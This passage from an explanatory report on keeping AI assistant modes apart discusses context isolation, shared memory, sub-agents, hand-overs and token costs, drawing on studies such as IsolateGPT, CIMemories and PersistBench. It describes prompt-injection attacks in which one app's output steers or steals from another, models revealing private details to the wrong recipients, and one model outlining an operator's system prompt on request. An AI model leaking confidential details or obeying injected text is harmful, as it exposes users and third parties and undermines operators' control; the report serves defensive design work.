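A second model can check a message's content as well as its destination. Auto mode's classifier is meant to block outgoing text containing sensitive details that the user hasn't authorised for that recipient, so it might well catch the complainant's name. It would be much less likely to catch a coolly worded thank-you or the promise of a fresh start, since neither is confidential in itself. It also couldn't compare the draft with the complaint, because it never receives the results of file reads.

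Permission checks can protect information if they act before the model reads it. A ban on opening the personnel folder works in a conversation that has been in announcements mode from the start. The harness could also permanently block a conversation from posting or sending anything once it has opened a personnel file. This would stop the assistant from publishing the leak, although the manager could still copy the text by hand. After a morning working on the complaint, she would also need to start a new conversation to post her press release.

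## How are conversations kept apart, and what still passes between them?

When the manager opens a new conversation for her press release, she is using structural separation, which keeps one mode's material out of another mode's context window. But in the afternoon she usually needs something from the morning, such as the name and start date of the new head of sales, and whatever carries those details across can also carry the complaint.

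### Who starts the new conversation

In the simplest design, the user keeps the conversations apart. Each mode has its own conversation, and the harness starts the one for announcements with that mode's system prompt and tools, the press folder and the manager's request. Nothing returns to the personnel conversation unless the manager or the harness moves it there.

The main agent starts a sub-agent's conversation by writing a description of the task, which the harness puts into the sub-agent's fresh context. When the sub-agent finishes, its report goes back to the main conversation, but the documents it read and its failed attempts do not.

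This keeps bulky or untrustworthy material out of the main conversation. It is less effective at keeping the main conversation from influencing the sub-agent, because the model that writes the task description has read everything in the main conversation. If the model in the personnel conversation delegates the press release, its description might say "welcome the new head of sales warmly, but don't praise the predecessor's leadership". The sub-agent then writes much the same press release as it would have if it had received the complaint.

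A coordinator that has read neither mode's files could delegate to both instead. Its first task descriptions would be harmless, but both modes report back to it, so its context gradually fills with summaries of the complaint. The design then needs some control over what enters and leaves the coordinator.

### Processes in an operating system

This problem arose in operating systems when several programs began to share one computer. The solution was the process, a running program with its own memory that other programs can't read. Programs exchange data only through explicit channels, such as a pipe that feeds one program's output to the next. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls access to everything they share.

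Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, apply this scheme to agents. The harness corresponds to the kernel, the context window to memory, and tools to the requests a program makes to the kernel. The model corresponds to an untrusted user whom anyone might deceive, so the protection has to work even when the model does the wrong thing.

None of the four popular open-source agents examined in May 2026 (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) had a deliberate policy for isolating one task's context from another's. Tools that run one after another write their results into the same context, where a faulty tool's output can affect how the agent uses the next tool. Compaction sometimes removes old material, but only as a side effect. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach but does not separate the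 material already in its context.

The finding doesn't extend to coding assistants, which Pirch and colleagues excluded because their makers control them more tightly. Some coding assistants do use sub-agents with fresh contexts. For the agents they studied, they suggest giving each tool call a context that holds only the data it needs, with explicit channels for passing data in and out, which they consider feasible.

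### A separate context for each app

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) proposes something similar for ChatGPT apps, which are other companies' programs that run inside a chat. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 in May 2026. All the apps in a chat share one context with the user, so ChatGPT can take a departure time from a flight app and enter it in a calendar app, but text from one app can also influence how ChatGPT uses another.

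Their design works as follows:

1. The user's own conversation is the main context, and no app can write to it directly.
2. When the user needs an app, the platform creates a fresh context for it. The main model summarises the relevant part of the conversation, and the app's context starts with that summary.
3. Anything the app sends to the model stays in the app's context.
4. When the app has a result, the main model acts as a mediator and inspects the result before adding it to the main context.

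The comparison with an operating system fails at the last step. A kernel can check who sent a message and whether the sender has permission, then pass the message on without acting on its content. The main model has to read the result to judge it, and by then the text is in its context. A hotel app might return a list of hotels with a remark that the user always prefers this city. No fixed rule can distinguish such a remark from a helpful note, so Wang, Jha and Lin describe the protection as probabilistic.

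The check is easier when the result isn't free text. If an app may return only a price and a date, ordinary code can verify both, and there is little room for an instruction. One proposal is for apps to declare in advance what their results are for, so that the mediator can reject anything that doesn't fit.

### IsolateGPT

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, had already built and measured a system of this kind. A central hub deals with the user, and each app runs in a spoke, a separate process with its own model instance and its own memory. Suppose the user wants to e-mail a report that is stored on a cloud drive:

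1. The hub's operator, which is ordinary code, receives the request. A model in the hub, the planner, chooses the e-mail app and notes that the drive app may have to help.
2. The hub keeps a record of the user's dealings with every app. It selects the data that the e-mail app needs and, with the user's permission, passes this data and the request to the e-mail spoke.
3. The model in the e-mail spoke makes its own plan and asks the hub for help with fetching a file. It has a list of functions that other apps might offer, but no information on which apps the user has installed.
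4. The hub's operator supplies the format for the request and the reply, with a temporary identifier in place of the other app's name.
5. The request goes to the drive spoke through the hub, and the reply comes back the same way. The user approves each message.
6. Before the e-mail app sends anything, the user has to confirm it.

Ordinary code carries the messages, so nothing written in a message can change where it goes. The code also drops any message in the wrong format. It can check dates and whole numbers by itself, but the user has to screen free text. To help the user, the hub adds a warning when a request doesn't match the hub's plan.

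Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a version with the same features in which all apps share one context. Both used GPT-4. They took 1,054 attacks from an existing benchmark and added 544, in which an app tries to take over another app or steal data. Of all these attacks, 20.2% succeeded against VanillaGPT. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and each request carried a warning.

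An attack on IsolateGPT therefore succeeds only if the user approves it. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often users would approve one, but Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that many might.

Two smaller tests involved no attacker, so they more closely resemble the use of operating modes. In one, the user had installed a fiction-writing app with instructions to be imaginative and a symptom checker with instructions to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and pain, VanillaGPT mixed a story with a diagnosis, while IsolateGPT loaded only the symptom checker and gave a plain answer.

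In the other test, the user told a health app about recent heart surgery while booking a doctor's appointment, and later booked a flight. VanillaGPT passed the information about the surgery to the travel app. IsolateGPT kept the two apps' contexts separate as intended, but its hub had the medical details in shared memory and tried to pass them on too. Only the user's refusal stopped it. The booking then failed because information was missing, and the user had to type it in.

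Isolation did not make the answers worse. These are the average times for 103 ordinary requests:

| Kind of request | Shared context | IsolateGPT | Correct final answers (both systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | scored differently |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 100% |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 100% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 95% |

For requests without an app, Wu and colleagues measured how closely each answer resembled a reference answer, and the two systems scored almost the same. IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer for about three quarters of the requests. In a sample of a tenth of the requests, it cost 1.85 times as much as the other system.

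Planning and selecting data from memory took nearly all the extra time, and models do both once in the hub and again in each spoke. The test started every spoke from nothing, which a product in daily use wouldn't need to do. But the system granted all permissions automatically, so the times leave out the minutes a person would spend reading requests. The manager's assistant has two modes that mostly work alone, so the row for one app is probably the best guide to the delay she would notice.

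### One remembered sentence

Most assistants have a persistent memory similar to the central record in IsolateGPT's hub. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), assistants increasingly insert this memory into the system prompt as plain text.

Suppose the company keeps the manager's two modes in separate conversations but gives them one shared memory. At midday, the assistant saves a sentence: "The user is handling a complaint against the head of sales." In the afternoon, the harness puts that sentence into the new conversation before she types anything. It doesn't include the allegations, but it could still lead the model to write a cool farewell. The guarantee that comes from leaving the complaint out no longer holds, because the afternoon's input now depends on what happened in the morning. The sentence also arrives in a system message, which ranks above anything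 the manager types.

The remembered sentence doesn't have to mention the complaint. "The user prefers brief, neutral references to the head of sales" looks like a preference about style, and a filter for confidential terms would let it through.

Memories that are harmless separately can also reveal private information when combined. If one memory says that the manager asked about settlement terms in May and another says that the head of sales leaves in June, a model can infer that the two are connected. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* presents MemJoin, a 2026 benchmark for hidden privacy risks of this kind across sessions.

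Deleting the morning's conversation would not delete a memory saved from it, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any files or connected apps that contain it.

### Hand-overs, shared files and copying

Some information has to pass between conversations, and a hand-over is the deliberate way to transfer it. The risk depends on who writes the hand-over and in what form. If a model that has read the complaint writes a free-text summary, the complaint may influence the summary, just as it may influence a press release. A form with fields for the new head's name, job title and start date leaves much less room for that influence, and the manager can check it quickly.

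Shared files pass information between modes without anyone deciding to share it. If both modes can open the same folder, a note saved in one is available in the other. A name alone can be enough. If the harness loads a list of folders, one called "complaint-head-of-sales" reveals most of what the model shouldn't have. Each mode therefore needs its own working folder as well as its own conversation.

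The user can also carry material from one conversation to another. The manager might paste a paragraph from her case notes because it describes the sales team well. Products make this easy. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains how to drag an existing chat into a project, a folder of related chats and files, and how to save a reply as a source for later chats there. Either step could bring the morning's work into an announcements project. Users can also link a Slack channel or a Google Drive folder to a project. The help page states only that ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before a connected app searches outside the project.

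### How ChatGPT divides its memory

OpenAI introduced project-only memory in August 2025. Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, welcomed it as the control over older conversations that the memory feature had lacked. By late 2026, ChatGPT had several settings that differ in what they let in and out:

| Setting | What can come in | What can go out |
|---|---|---|
| Project with default memory, most plans | Saved memories and chats from outside the project | Other conversations can refer to its chats |
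| Project with default memory, Enterprise and Edu | Saved memories, but no chats from outside | Other conversations cannot refer to its chats |
| Project with project-only memory | Only chats and files from the same project | Other conversations cannot refer to its chats |
| Temporary chat, personalized | Existing memories and custom instructions | Nothing, unless the user saves the chat |
| Temporary chat, unpersonalized | No memories or custom instructions | Nothing, unless the user saves the chat |
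| Locked chat | Regular memory | New messages don't personalize regular chats |

The manager would need two projects with project-only memory. The default setting would not be enough on most plans, so she would have to change it in each project separately. The change can take a few hours to take effect. Shared projects use project-only memory automatically, so that one member's memories don't reach the others.

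Since late August 2026, temporary chats have been able to read existing memories. Personalization is on by default, and a user who doesn't want it has to choose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, because the setting can't be changed once the conversation begins. Notebookcheck found both versions on a free account in Germany on 29 August.

Users also can't check the separation the way a developer with access to the harness's log can. ChatGPT doesn't list a project's memories, and the sources it displays under a reply may not include everything that influenced it.

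OpenAI started with a one-way division for health information. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from January 2026, describes a space with its own memories that could draw on other chats when useful, but health information would "never flow back". A one-way division would also suit the manager. Personnel mode can safely read announcements because they are public, so the division only needs to stop personnel information from reaching the announcements.

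The feature reached US users in July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and the separation of health memories now seems looser. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Policy* advises people who want a conversation that creates no memories to use a temporary chat or turn memory off. This would hardly be necessary if health memories were still kept separate. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* recommends using a separate account for another person's records, or a separate project with project-only memory.

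### How often memories appear in the wrong place

Dividing memory would matter less if models reliably used each memory only where it belonged. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered details on subjects such as money, health, housing and relationships. The model received all of these details and wrote messages to particular recipients, such as a landlord about a lease or a bank about a loan. On average, a task called for about 7 of the details and ruled out about 84.

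To decide which details belonged where, the researchers had GPT-5 answer as people with three different attitudes to privacy, and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. A second model then checked which details each message stated outright. Every model wrote five messages per task:

| Model | Details revealed at least once where they didn't belong | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
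| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In one case, a message to a landlord mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. In another, a message to an emergency room about symptoms mentioned a withheld bonus.

The figures in the middle column are running totals. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the details after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it wrote each message five times. Small risks add up over many messages, as they do over the turns of a long session. A detail with a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in each message has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in 130 messages. A manager who tries the assistant a few times and finds nothing wrong therefore learns little about how much it will reveal over a year of use.

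Prompts that stressed privacy reduced the leaks, but GPT-5 then also left out necessary details. Reducing the number of unsuitable memories worked better. When the researchers kept the necessary details constant and added more unsuitable memories, leaks rose steadily while the share of necessary details included stayed the same. This supports giving each mode its own memory.

Separate memory can't solve every problem that Mireshghallah and colleagues found, though. Models often chose the right subject and then said too much about it. In messages to a financial aid office, for example, GPT-5 included financial details that the office didn't need. The same problem arises within personnel mode, where the salary must stay out of the line manager's letter.

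*PersistBench* tests for a subtler failure, in which a memory distorts an answer on another subject. Pulipaka and colleagues used 200 such cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories, and had a model grade the answers from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence from the memories. A tested model failed a case if at least one of its three answers scored 3 or higher. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, with rates from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

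These rates are much higher than a user would see in everyday use, because the researchers had searched for cases that make models fail. But the memories themselves clearly caused many of the failures, which fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped memories between cases at random. Models failed in about half of the cases where the question repeated a phrase from a memory, as the manager's request would repeat "head of sales".

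Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Other tests had similar results. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues report that workplace agents disclosed sensitive material in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. *BenchPreS* tested whether models apply a user's stored preferences in messages to third parties where those preferences don't belong. It found that the models best at following preferences also overapplied them more often.

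A harness can filter memories before the model reads them, usually by relevance. Pulipaka and colleagues tried admitting only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. With a strict threshold, the average failure rate on their cases fell from 50% to 0%, but the models then failed 97% of the tests in which they needed a memory, up from 20%. When a second model selected the memories instead, the average failure rate fell only to 31%, but the models failed fewer of the tests that required a memory than they did with the strict threshold.

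For operating modes, the filter should check whether the mode may use a memory, rather than whether the memory is relevant. A relevance filter would probably let the complaint in, because it is about the same person as the press release. The harness can record which modes may use a memory when it saves it. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a similar check, based on audience, before a memory enters the context. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) applies authorization throughout a memory's life.

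### What a separate conversation cannot see

Separation also removes context that a model may need to act safely. A message that looks ordinary on its own can be worrying given what the same person wrote the day before. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even if the user has turned memory off.

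Dividing a task has a similar effect. A sub-agent instructed to delete old records has no information about a freeze the user ordered an hour earlier unless the task description includes it. Someone could also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless, and a model that receives only one part can't judge the whole.

A new conversation can lack the mode's rules. ChatGPT's study mode and scheduled study hours don't apply in projects, so a student can avoid them by working in a project. Harnesses that start sub-agents have to pass the current mode's restrictions on to them, as Claude Code does with its permission modes.

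In the manager's case, the settlement might include a promise that the company won't comment on why the head of sales is leaving. Announcements mode needs that restriction, but a hand-over containing "do not comment on the reasons for this departure" hints that there is something to hide. The company can avoid this with a standing rule that announcements never give reasons for any departure. That rule is in the context whether or not there has been a complaint, so it reveals nothing about this departure.

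A standing rule can't cover every case, so the company might add a reviewer, a person or a model, to read both the personnel file and the finished draft. If the reviewer can answer only yes or no, each answer reveals very little about the complaint to announcements mode. The harness should still limit the number of attempts, because revising the draft after every refusal can gradually reveal what the reviewer objects to.

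## What does separation cost in coherence, effort and money?

A separate conversation leaves out the complaint, but also everything else from the morning that might have helped. Someone has to notice what is missing and supply it, and even then the work from the two conversations may not fit together. Separation can raise or lower the computing bill. Two long conversations usually cost less than one very long one, while many short conversations with long briefings can cost several times as much.

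### Decisions that do not fit together

Suppose the settlement letter says that the head of sales is leaving "by mutual agreement" at the end of June. The assistant in announcements mode, which has never seen the letter, writes that the head of sales "has decided to step down" in July. Each text looks fine on its own, but the company has given two conflicting accounts of the same departure.

In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems, which divide a task among several agents with separate context windows. Chase (2025), in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, quotes Cognition's principle that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". Cognition's example was a clone of the game Flappy Bird. As Floyd recounts in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, two agents that couldn't see each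 other's work diverged, and giving each of them the full task didn't solve the problem. A task description can't include choices that the other agent hasn't made yet, such as how the graphics should look. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a session with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, compares the arrangement to a game of telephone.

A day after Cognition's post, Anthropic described a research system that seemed to contradict it. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five sub-agents, which search in parallel and report back. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the main result, that this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. For example, it found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed after running one slow search after another.

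However, the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. Anthropic wrote that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of separate contexts, since a single agent given almost four times as many tokens might have closed some of the gap.

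Chase argues that the two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest, because Cognition's agents mostly write and Anthropic's mostly read. If two sub-agents find conflicting facts, the lead agent can compare them, but two conflicting pieces of code may be hard to reconcile. Anthropic had a single agent write the final report, but its sub-agents still had coordination problems when their instructions were too short. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

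### What the two companies say now

Cognition (2026) revised its position in an April blog post, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. It now uses several agents, but only in designs where "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes the changes and the others contribute advice and criticism.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes a code review setup in which Devin writes the code and a second agent reviews it without having seen the conversation that produced it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Devin then uses what it knows of the user's wishes to discard findings that are out of scope. Cognition believes the reviewer's fresh context helps because it is short and because the reviewer has to work out what the code does without relying on the user's instructions, which may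 be mistaken. The figures don't test this explanation, since they include no reviewer that had read the original conversation.

Anthropic has become more cautious about multi-agent systems. *Building multi-agent systems* reports that some teams spent months on elaborate designs, then got equivalent results from a single agent with a better prompt. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information each part needs rather than by the type of work. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

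That advice counts against separate conversations for planning and editing, since Anthropic lists planning and implementing one feature among the things not to split. But Anthropic recommends separate agents when a single agent would have to switch between "conflicting behavioral modes", such as strict compliance checks and free brainstorming. It says this gives more consistent results, but gives no figures. The manager's two modes seem a good candidate for separate agents because they call for different behaviour and share only a few facts. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises starting with the simplest design that could work.

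It is unclear how much other work divides cleanly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* expects most economically relevant tasks to do so, but calls the share an open problem. In *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination*, lambpetros reports a 2026 benchmark study by Li at the University of British Columbia in which converting multi-agent systems into a single agent with a set of skills cut token use by 53.7% and delay by 49.5%, with output of comparable quality. A company that has to keep a complaint out of one mode's context can't combine its agents this way.

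### What a hand-over saves and what it loses

A good hand-over can restore some of the missing context. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work it saves when one programming agent takes over from another. They interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 real programming tasks and had a second agent continue from the same files. The second agent received either the files alone, or the files with one of three records of the earlier work: the full log, a free-text summary, or a form with fixed fields. These are the results when both agents used the model Qwen3.6-27B:

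| Record of the earlier work | Tasks solved | Median steps | Median-run prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Free-text summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Form with fixed fields | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

Without a record, the second agent solved almost as many tasks but took about twice as many steps, because it had to reread files and rerun tests to find out what the first agent had done. Two other models also used fewer steps and tokens with every kind of record. The missing record mattered most when the first agent had already seen a test fail and begun to respond, since the files don't show what it had tried.

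The full log saved the most steps, but a company that separates modes for confidentiality can't use it, because the log would reintroduce the complaint. With this model, the form did nearly as well as the free-text summary, and it is easier to check for leaks.

Losses of information can accumulate when work passes through several conversations. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents and found that every model lost knowledge, mostly because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. According to the paper, notes contain conclusions, so an agent leaves out an observation whose importance it hasn't recognised, and the next agent can't combine that observation with its own. Summaries also tend to drop standing rules, as the experiments on compaction showed.

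The paper recommends keeping the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. With separate modes, personnel mode could consult its own full record when it fills in the form for announcements mode, but announcements mode should receive only the form.

No handoff format suits every model. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested six models on 300 programming tasks. A structured record produced better results than a recent transcript for at least one model on 231 tasks, but for all six on only 91. On a separate set of tasks, the structured record raised Kimi's scores by 6.05 points for continuing conversations and lowered them by 9.43 points for work that depended on the state of tools.

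### The user's effort

Users also have to repeat context when they start a new conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a travel laptop, adds a budget and a requirement for Linux, rejects one model and then asks "Which is better?" For that question to make sense in a new conversation, the user would have to name the two candidates and restate the budget, the Linux requirement and the model they rejected.

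Advice on writing hand-overs is plentiful. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests writing one, opening a clean session and checking whether the model can name the completed work, the open issues and the next check. It warns that a poor hand-over leads the model to propose approaches the user has already rejected.

Little is known about how much time this takes people. According to a manuscript developed with Claude and included in Çögenli's *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), people are advised to use hand-over documents, context files and routines for opening a session, but no empirical study establishes how many follow this advice or what it costs them. KC and Budathoki's measurements fill part of this gap, but only for agents.

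The manuscript examines 843 turns in which Çögenli developed a mobile app with an assistant over three and a half months. In 85 of those turns, Çögenli or the assistant moved information into a lasting document or updated one. The project's memory document went through six labelled versions, and 14 turns dealt with mistakes in the shared account of earlier work. When the assistant misremembered a decision, Çögenli's memory was the authority.

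The assistant did much of the record-keeping, including writing the sentence Çögenli used to open the next three sessions, so a harness could probably take over some of this work. But the decisions were hard to hand over one by one because, for example, the choice of features depended on the budget and the screen design. Çögenli also couldn't find stable boundaries for where the work of maintaining continuity began and ended, so the counts can't be converted into hours. They also describe only one person on one project.

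Small studies suggest that other users do similar work. In *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), several programmers said they had to rebuild their own understanding at the start of each session, and one also had to build up the agents' understanding. In *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026), a participant whose assistant lost track of earlier information moved the key points into a document and fed them back in.

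*MemUse* (2026) found that in sessions where users returned to earlier topics, longer messages went with lower satisfaction, which the paper attributes to the effort of explaining things again. However, users were slightly more satisfied in sessions where they brought up or repeated earlier information themselves than in sessions where the assistant volunteered it. That difference may be due to chance (p = 0.086), and both results are correlations. Neither shows whether a user would rather repeat a few facts or have an assistant that remembers everything.

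### Typing into the wrong window

Separate conversations also require the user to keep track of which one is open. In interface design, a mode error is a slip in which a person acts as if another mode were active, such as typing a password with Caps Lock on. Users can make this error in a single conversation by forgetting to switch modes, and in separate conversations by typing into the wrong window.

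The consequences of using the wrong conversation depend on which one it is. If the manager asks for the press release in the personnel conversation, the model writes it with the complaint in its context. A permission check can stop the assistant from posting the release, and the refusal may alert her to the mistake. If she types a question about the complaint into the announcements conversation, no permission check will catch it, and she has to abandon that conversation and start another.

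We don't know how often people make such slips with assistants. A product can make them less likely by giving each mode a different colour and showing the current mode's name beside the text box. It could also ask for confirmation when the user pastes text copied from the other mode.

The effort grows with the number of conversations. In a sponsored post, *Genie lessons nobody wants agents*, the programmer Beck describes having to remember what each agent was doing and when to interrupt. Beck has never managed to run two agents on the same code "without my head exploding". The manager's job is easier because she works in one conversation at a time and each has its own subject.

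### Counting the tokens

A model reads the whole conversation again at every turn, so the total rises roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the software processes everything afresh each time. A conversation of n turns then reads 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in all. Here are three ways to arrange 40 turns:

| Arrangement | Tokens read |
|---|---|
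| One conversation of 40 turns | 820,000 |
| Two conversations of 20 turns, with a 2,000-token hand-over to the second | 460,000 |
| Twenty conversations of 2 turns, each with a 20,000-token briefing | 860,000 |

With two conversations, the model reads 210,000 tokens of each conversation's own turns, plus 2,000 tokens of hand-over at each of the second conversation's 20 turns. With twenty conversations, it reads only 60,000 tokens from the turns and 800,000 from the briefings.

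Separation therefore costs little when the user rarely switches modes. It becomes expensive when she switches often and each switch starts a new conversation that needs most of the same background. The length of the briefing matters as much as the number of switches. The twenty short conversations would read only 140,000 tokens with briefings of 2,000 tokens, but would cost as much as the single long conversation with briefings of 19,000. If the manager instead keeps two conversations open and moves between them, each retains its history and needs only occasional updates.

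Anthropic's figure of 3 to 10 times as many tokens is for multi-agent systems, which copy the same context to several agents that also exchange messages and summarise their results for each other. The manager's two conversations need only one short hand-over, so separating them should add fewer tokens.

### Caching and delay

The software can store the keys and values the model has already computed, which is called caching, instead of processing everything again. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the software reuses the stored keys and values and processes only the new tokens. A change near the beginning makes everything stored after it unusable, because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it.

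Suppose a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, and ignore any charge for storage. The same arrangements then cost as much as this many new tokens:

| Arrangement | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|
| One conversation of 40 turns | 118,000 |
| Two conversations of 20 turns | 84,000 |
| Twenty conversations with different briefings | 482,000 |
| Twenty conversations with the same briefing | 140,000 |

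Caching makes the single long conversation much cheaper, because most of what the model reads at each turn is text it has already processed. Two conversations still cost less than one, but the saving is smaller. With caching, the cost of twenty conversations with different briefings rises from 5% more than the single conversation to about four times as much, because the software has to process every briefing as new text. If a model writes those briefings, the company also pays for that output.

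New conversations can share cached text if the text that never changes, such as the mode's rules and the company's style guide, comes first and anything specific to that day comes last. Caches expire, though, so if the manager returns to a conversation after a long break, the software may have to process its whole history again.

Switching modes within one conversation can also invalidate the cache. If a harness puts the system prompt and tool descriptions first, as Codex does, removing a tool or rewriting the system prompt to change modes would force it to reprocess the whole history. Adding a mode instruction at the end avoids this, which makes it the cheapest form of enforcement, though also the weakest.

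Reprocessing also delays the reply, because the model can't produce its first word until it has read the new context. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SmoothAgent* that this wait rises sharply when a harness summarises a conversation, moves parts of it to files or starts a sub-agent. Their system processes the new context in advance, in the background, and swaps in the result when the agent needs it. This made the wait up to 11.9 times shorter.

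The method works when the new text doesn't depend on anything that hasn't happened yet. A harness could process the rules of announcements mode and the press folder while the manager is still working on the complaint. It couldn't process the hand-over until she had decided what to put in it, but a form with a name, a job title and a date takes very little time.

### What a fresh start gains

A new conversation can also improve the answers. For *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete tasks into separate requirements, and a simulated user revealed one per turn, as *The Handoff Tax* (2026) explains. On average, the 15 models they tested did 39% worse than when they got the complete task at once. With the separate requirements in a single message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording, so most of the loss came from spreading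 the requirements over several turns.

The models often attempted a full answer before they had all the requirements, and then built on their early mistakes. Laban and colleagues advised users to have the model list everything they had asked for, then take that list to a new conversation. This hand-over puts the requirements in one place and leaves out the failed attempts.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% can't be used to estimate how much a current model loses. Gamage's trials of rules over 25 turns suggest that newer models vary widely, but Gamage didn't repeat the comparison between one message and several. A company could run that comparison on its own model by taking finished conversations, collecting the user's requirements from each into one message, and comparing the results.

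The gain depends on whether the user already knows what she wants. If the manager can state the name, start date, length and tone in one message, starting a new conversation takes her little effort and may give her a better first draft. If she works out what she wants by reacting to drafts, her reactions are part of the instructions, and she has to reconstruct them in each new conversation.

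## Which approach proved more reliable when the two were compared?

In most published comparisons, separation protected a model from unwanted text better than instructions did, though some models did better with a firm instruction. Most of this evidence comes from tests with hostile text, and little of it from people switching between ordinary modes. The one comparison of two assistants with modes involved only one user.

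### System A and System B

Cheng and Song describe an assistant, System A, that one of them built for personal use in February 2026. It had three modes. Analytical mode handled ordinary reasoning, emotional mode drew on a file about the user's values and self-image, and meta mode examined the assistant itself. All three shared one conversation, with written rules against using the personal file outside emotional mode. The rules were elaborate, with confirmations at each switch, lists of forbidden behaviour and a procedure for handling quotations from the user. The user kept the whole history and often had the model retrieve earlier exchanges.

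Cheng and Song report that the user was handing decisions over to System A within 48 hours. In a screen-sharing session, an observer watched the user type the observer's remarks into the model instead of answering them. When another observer sent written criticism, the user replied with text written by System A and did not disclose this. Cheng and Song attribute these problems to the shared context. The text of the personal file loaded in emotional mode was still there in meta mode, and an analysis of the assistant turned into an analysis of the user.

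In System B, the user had to delete the conversation and open a new one to change modes, so the personal file was absent from analytical and meta mode. Cheng and Song report no similar failure. This separation also meant that the model could no longer take the user's feelings into account when it analysed something.

This is weak evidence for separation. The same person designed both systems, used them and analysed the results, and one of the observers later became a co-author. Cheng and Song acknowledge that they can't rule out a clinical explanation for the user's behaviour. Tiredness is another possible cause, because the user finished System A overnight and built System B after a long sleep.

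System B also had little chance to fail. Its first documented use was help with an e-mail on 11 February. The day before, the user had gone back to System A once more and found it boring. Since System A had already lost its appeal, the uneventful e-mail task in System B can't show that the new design made the difference.

Besides changing the isolation method, the user also removed passages that invited the model to speculate about the user's psychology. New rules required every conversation to start with a choice of mode and of whether the model could question the premises of the discussion. System B still depended partly on instructions. When a task belonged to another mode, a written rule required the model to stop working and keep asking for a new conversation, but no software enforced this.

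The user later abandoned both systems after concluding that safety depended more on the user's intentions than on the design. Someone who wants to get around a barrier between conversations can, for example, paste text from one into the other.

The case is also weak evidence because it shows how a person behaved, whereas the claim is about what a model does with text. Cheng and Song didn't compare meta-mode replies written with and without the personal file in the context. Their softmax argument doesn't depend on the case, which adds little support to it.

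Cheng and Song report one failure that is easier to interpret. In meta mode, the user told the model to analyse its own instructions, and it outlined the platform operator's system prompt in 15 main parts. They treat this as the same failure at a higher rank. However, separate conversations wouldn't have prevented it, because the operator's system prompt is part of every conversation.

### A planner that never reads the documents

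Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a document or web page, offers better-controlled comparisons. Prompt-based defences, which work much like a mode instruction, leave the hostile text in the context window and help the model recognise it. One repeats the user's task after the document, and another marks or encodes all outside text.

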